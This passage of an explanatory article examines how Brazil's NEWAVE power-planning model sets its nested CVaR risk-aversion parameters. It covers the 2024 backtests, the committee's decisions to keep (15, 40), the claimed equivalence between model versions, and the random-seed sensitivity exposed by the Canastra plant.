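Here $Q_t(v,\xi)$ is the lowest cost from month $t$ onwards, given stored water $v$ and inflow $\xi$. It includes the risk-weighted cost of later months, so the objective is nested.

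Two sources confirm this. The first is *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2025), a report for the 2026 decision from CT PMO/PLD, the technical committee of the grid and market operators. An annex explains that α selects the worst scenarios in the backward step and λ sets their weight in each new line. (The cover date, February 2025, must be a mistake, since the report cites documents from December 2025.) The second, *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), describes the Brazilian planning method, published by Maceira and colleagues in 2015, as a combination of nested CVaR and expectation.

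With the official pair, a scenario in the worst 15% has a weight of

$$0.6 + \frac{0.4}{0.15} \approx 3.27$$

times its probability, and any other scenario has a weight of 0.6. Sil (2026), in *CMSE decides today the future of CVaR and mobilizes the electricity sector*, describes the setting as a 40% weight on the worst 15% of scenarios. Their actual share is 0.15 × 3.27, or 49%, because they also count towards the mean.

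These weights can change which plants run. Suppose an extra megawatt-hour of stored water would save R\$50 next month in 85% of cases and R\$600 in the driest 15%. The water's mean value is R\$132.50, so a planner who minimises expected cost would not run a plant with a fuel cost of R\$200 to save it. With the official weights, the water is worth about R\$320, so the planner would run the plant.

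The weights multiply from month to month. Two worst-case months in a row get a weight of 3.27 × 3.27 ≈ 10.7 times their probability, and three get about 35 times. If the objective applied once to the whole run, no sequence could get more than 3.27 times its probability. A full year of worst-case months gets about 1.5 million times its probability, although its share of the total weight is only about 0.02%. So α = 15% does not mean the planners protect against the worst 15% of years.

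### The 2024 backtests

CPAMP chose the pair in 2024, when the model was about to change. The older version groups the country's 162 hydroelectric plants into 12 equivalent reservoirs. The newer hybrid model represents each plant separately for the first 12 months and groups them after that.

After trial runs with α at 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, CPAMP chose 15% because varying λ at that level covered a wide range of caution. It then re-ran the dispatch from January 2020 to December 2023 with several settings. The re-run shows how each setting would have affected reservoir management in that one period. It doesn't compare risk forecasts with outcomes, as a bank's backtest does.

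| Model and setting | Thermal generation (average MW) | Thermal cost (R\$ billion) | Storage, end of 2020 | Storage, end of 2021 | Storage, end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, (25, 35) | 7,391 | 56.9 | 27.5% | 29.9% | 58.3% |
| Hybrid, (25, 35) | 7,128 | 54.9 | 21.3% | 25.9% | 58.8% |
| Hybrid, (15, 35) | 7,238 | 55.7 | 22.7% | 27.9% | 58.6% |
| Hybrid, (15, 40) | 7,422 | 57.0 | 24.3% | 30.3% | 60.6% |
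| Hybrid, (15, 45) | 7,589 | 58.3 | 26.3% | 31.1% | 62.0% |
| Hybrid, (15, 50) | 7,780 | 60.1 | 28.1% | 33.8% | 60.4% |

CPAMP recommended the hybrid model with (15, 40), mainly because it ended 2022 and 2023 with more water than the older model at almost the same cost. But the end of 2020 matters more for safety, because a very dry year followed, and the recommended setting left storage about three percentage points lower at that point than the older model did.

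Changing λ makes little difference once a drought is obvious. In 2020, thermal generation in the hybrid model rose from 8,352 average megawatts at the least cautious setting to 10,018 at the most cautious. By 2021, the drought was obvious and nearly every available thermal plant was already running, so thermal generation differed by no more than 100 megawatts across all five settings.

Actual thermal generation in 2021 was 12,365 average megawatts, more than in any of the simulations. The authorities can order plants to run even when the programs don't schedule them, and the programs also enforce minimum reservoir levels, so the CVaR setting is only one part of the system's protection.

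These backtests involved some hindsight because CPAMP replaced the original forecasts for small plants, wind and solar power with figures from later months' programmes. It did this for every simulated setting, so the settings can still be compared with each other, but comparing them with the real operators' costs would be unfair.

CPAMP also tested the settings against the reference curve, a set of storage levels the authorities use to decide how much thermal generation to call for as the reservoirs fall. For this test it simulated 2024 under four combinations of low inflow and starting storage. It did not use 2020–2023, partly because those years had no comparable curve.

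With inflows at 60% of average and low reservoirs, the hybrid model at (15, 40) supplied 86.3% of the required thermal generation at a cost of R\$25.3 billion, while the older model supplied 88.3% at a cost of R\$29.3 billion. With inflows at 80% of average, the hybrid model supplied 85.0% and the older model 71.5%. In the other two scenarios, which started with fuller reservoirs, every setting met the requirement in full.

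### A yearly decision

The Electricity Sector Monitoring Committee (CMSE), a government body, makes the final decision. In a July 2025 resolution, it set a yearly timetable (CMSE, 2025). The committee gives guidance on the desired level of risk by 20 December and reviews a technical assessment by 15 February. A public consultation follows, and the committee decides by 20 May. The new setting applies from the first operating week of the next year.

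For 2026, the committee used a shortened procedure. CMSE's *Ata da 308ª Reunião (Extraordinária)* (2025), the minutes of its 30 July meeting, records the decision to keep (15, 40). Of the settings that were about as risk-averse as the model in force or more so, (15, 40) had the lowest thermal cost.

In December 2025, the committee asked for the level of caution to stay the same. CT PMO/PLD therefore tested λ at 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, all with α = 15%, in four dry scenarios for 2026. The setting (15, 35) was the least cautious one that met the reference curve's requirement on average. The setting in force supplied about 106% of the requirement.

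CT PMO/PLD found that (15, 40) was closest to the current level of risk aversion. This result was almost certain because the current case also uses (15, 40), and the test version differed from it only in details such as the number of rounds and slightly lower minimum reservoir levels. The comparison can show that nothing has changed, but not whether the current level is right.

The test had also become more lenient in one respect. The 2024 formula counted only shortfalls, while the 2026 formula let a surplus in one month make up for a shortfall in another. If the curve requires 10 units in each of two months and the model supplies 14 and then 6, the 2024 formula gives 80% and the 2026 formula gives 100%. Reservoirs also stayed above the curve throughout two of the four scenarios, where the formula can't give less than 100%. The average can therefore be 100% even if the model falls short in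 the most dangerous months.

The consultation ran from 24 February to 10 April 2026. Comerc, an energy trading company, argued that NEWAVE did not converge adequately, that the scenarios were too extreme to distinguish between settings, and that the process lacked objective criteria. It recommended (15, 30), with (15, 35) as a second choice. According to Sil, seven industry associations also backed (15, 30). They estimated that keeping (15, 40) would cost consumers about R\$3 billion for only 0.4 percentage points more water in storage.

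The critics include energy traders and large consumers with a direct interest in prices, but CT PMO/PLD's own finding that (15, 35) meets the requirement supports part of their case. The critics' cost comparison is less convincing, because the extra cost is meant to reduce the chance and severity of a shortage, and 0.4 points of storage could matter a great deal in one year and not at all in another.

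The committee postponed its decision from May to June so that the simulations could include the results of a capacity auction held in March. On 10 June it kept (15, 40) for 2027. *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco*, the energy ministry's announcement, gives three main reasons: the setting is closest to the current level of risk aversion, system charges and the need for special orders to run thermal plants have fallen in recent years, and a stable setting makes it easier to see the effects of recent changes to the models.

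The fall in charges is weak evidence that the level is right. Charges also fall when water is plentiful, as it was in 2023. And when a more cautious setting makes the program itself schedule a thermal plant, more of the plant's cost goes into the energy price instead of the charges.

### Two settings for the same level of caution

The ministry also states that (15, 40) in the hybrid model is equivalent to (25, 35) in the older one. Both models are still in official use. The state planning company still uses the older one to study new power stations because the hybrid model is too slow for that work.

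In any one model, (15, 40) is at least as cautious as (25, 35), because it averages a more extreme tail and gives that tail more weight. In the water example, (25, 35) values the stored megawatt-hour at about R\$219 instead of R\$320. The two settings can match only if the models differ, as the backtests suggest they do. With (25, 35) in both, simulated fuel use was lower in the hybrid model, and its reservoirs ended 2020 with about six percentage points less water. The hybrid runs also used different minimum reservoir levels and penalties, so how each model represents the plants may not explain the whole difference.

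CT PMO/PLD checked the equivalence in its four scenarios for 2026. The table gives the hybrid model's average thermal generation and its marginal cost in the Southeast and Centre-West, relative to the older model at (25, 35). The marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour.

| Inflow (share of average) | Starting reservoirs | Generation at (15, 40), MW | Generation at (15, 45), MW | Marginal cost at (15, 40), R\$/MWh | Marginal cost at (15, 45), R\$/MWh |
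|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | As in January 2025 | −103 | +177 | −8 | +36 |
| 60% | As in January 2025 | −250 | +794 | −46 | +91 |
| 80% | As in January 2021 | −164 | +437 | −46 | +24 |
| 60% | As in January 2021 | −162 | +859 | −107 | +55 |

Of the five settings, (15, 40) matches the older model best overall, but it is slightly less cautious, with less thermal power and a lower marginal cost in all four scenarios. Its marginal cost is on average about R\$52 below the older model's, while that of (15, 45) is about R\$52 above. In the driest scenario, (15, 45) is clearly closer. "Equivalent" therefore means the setting on a coarse grid that is closest on average across four scenarios.

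Different (α, λ) pairs can also give similar results within the hybrid model. In a test of a dry July, (25, 45), (20, 40) and (15, 40) all had thermal costs close to those of the current case. This result partly answers Comerc's complaint that the main study considered only α = 15%. It also means that α and λ alone don't describe a level of caution. Someone who copied Brazil's (15, 40) into another country's model, or into a later version of NEWAVE, could get a very different policy.

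### A small plant and a random seed

In May 2025, the grid operator prepared a preliminary run for June that modeled one more plant, Canastra, separately. Earlier runs had counted its output in a block of small plants. Canastra has a capacity of only 44.8 megawatts, no storage reservoir and no other plants on its river. The average marginal cost rose markedly from the May run but returned to about its May level when some companies moved Canastra back into the block. On 28 May, the operator asked Cepel to investigate.

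Cepel's *Avaliação dos resultados do modelo NEWAVE com a representação explícita da usina* (2025) and a longer technical note, *Avaliação dos resultados do modelo NEWAVE com a inclusão da usina Canastra* (Oliveira, Lima and colleagues, 2026), found nothing wrong with the plant's data or equations. The main cause was that adding a plant to the hybrid model changed the random seeds, the starting values from which the program generates its inflow scenarios, so the two runs used different samples of scenarios.

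Oliveira and colleagues confirmed this in two ways. Changing only the seed affected the results more than adding or removing Canastra under the same seed. When they held the seed fixed, the results with and without Canastra were very close. The official run for June kept the plant in the block, so the preliminary jump did not become the official result.

The stopping rule also contributed to the difference between the two runs. They had stopped after different numbers of rounds, and giving them the same number reduced the difference, though not by enough to explain it. In the preliminary run, the lower bound had barely moved since the first rounds, which can make a calculation look finished, but it started to rise again when the operator forced the program to continue. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a policy can look cautious when its gradient has merely stalled.

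Risk aversion probably makes the result more sensitive to the seed. If the 20 inflows in the backward step are equally likely, the worst three make up the worst 15% and carry 49% of the weight. By a standard measure of effective sample size (one divided by the sum of the squared weights), the 20 inflows are equivalent to about 10.5 equally weighted ones. With (25, 35), they would be equivalent to about 14.6.

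Cepel also ran both models with the official seed and ten others. The older model's results varied about as much as the hybrid model's, so the older model already had the problem, although adding a plant had never triggered it. Using 50 inflows instead of 20 clearly narrowed the spread of the lower bound, and also doubling the maximum number of rounds to 100 made the marginal cost more stable over the whole period.

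Cepel has since released a version in which adding or removing a plant no longer changes the seeds. This makes runs easier to compare, but the official result still depends on one arbitrary sample. Oliveira and colleagues therefore also propose larger samples and drawing new inflows for the backward step during the calculation. In June 2026, the monitoring committee asked for a timetable of improvements, including better convergence.

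The choice of λ may have the same weakness, because CT PMO/PLD's 2026 comparison gives a single result for each setting in each scenario. In the driest scenario, raising λ from 35% to 40% lowered the marginal cost by R\$34, although more caution would normally raise it. In a simulated schedule for 15 January 2026, (15, 40) and (15, 50) used about 3,000 to 5,000 megawatts more thermal power than the other settings, including (15, 45), which lies between them. These differences may have real causes, such as water saved earlier in the year, but a single run can't separate them from the effect of the seed. If CT PMO/PLD ran every setting with the same ten or so seeds, it could see which differences are larger than the random variation.
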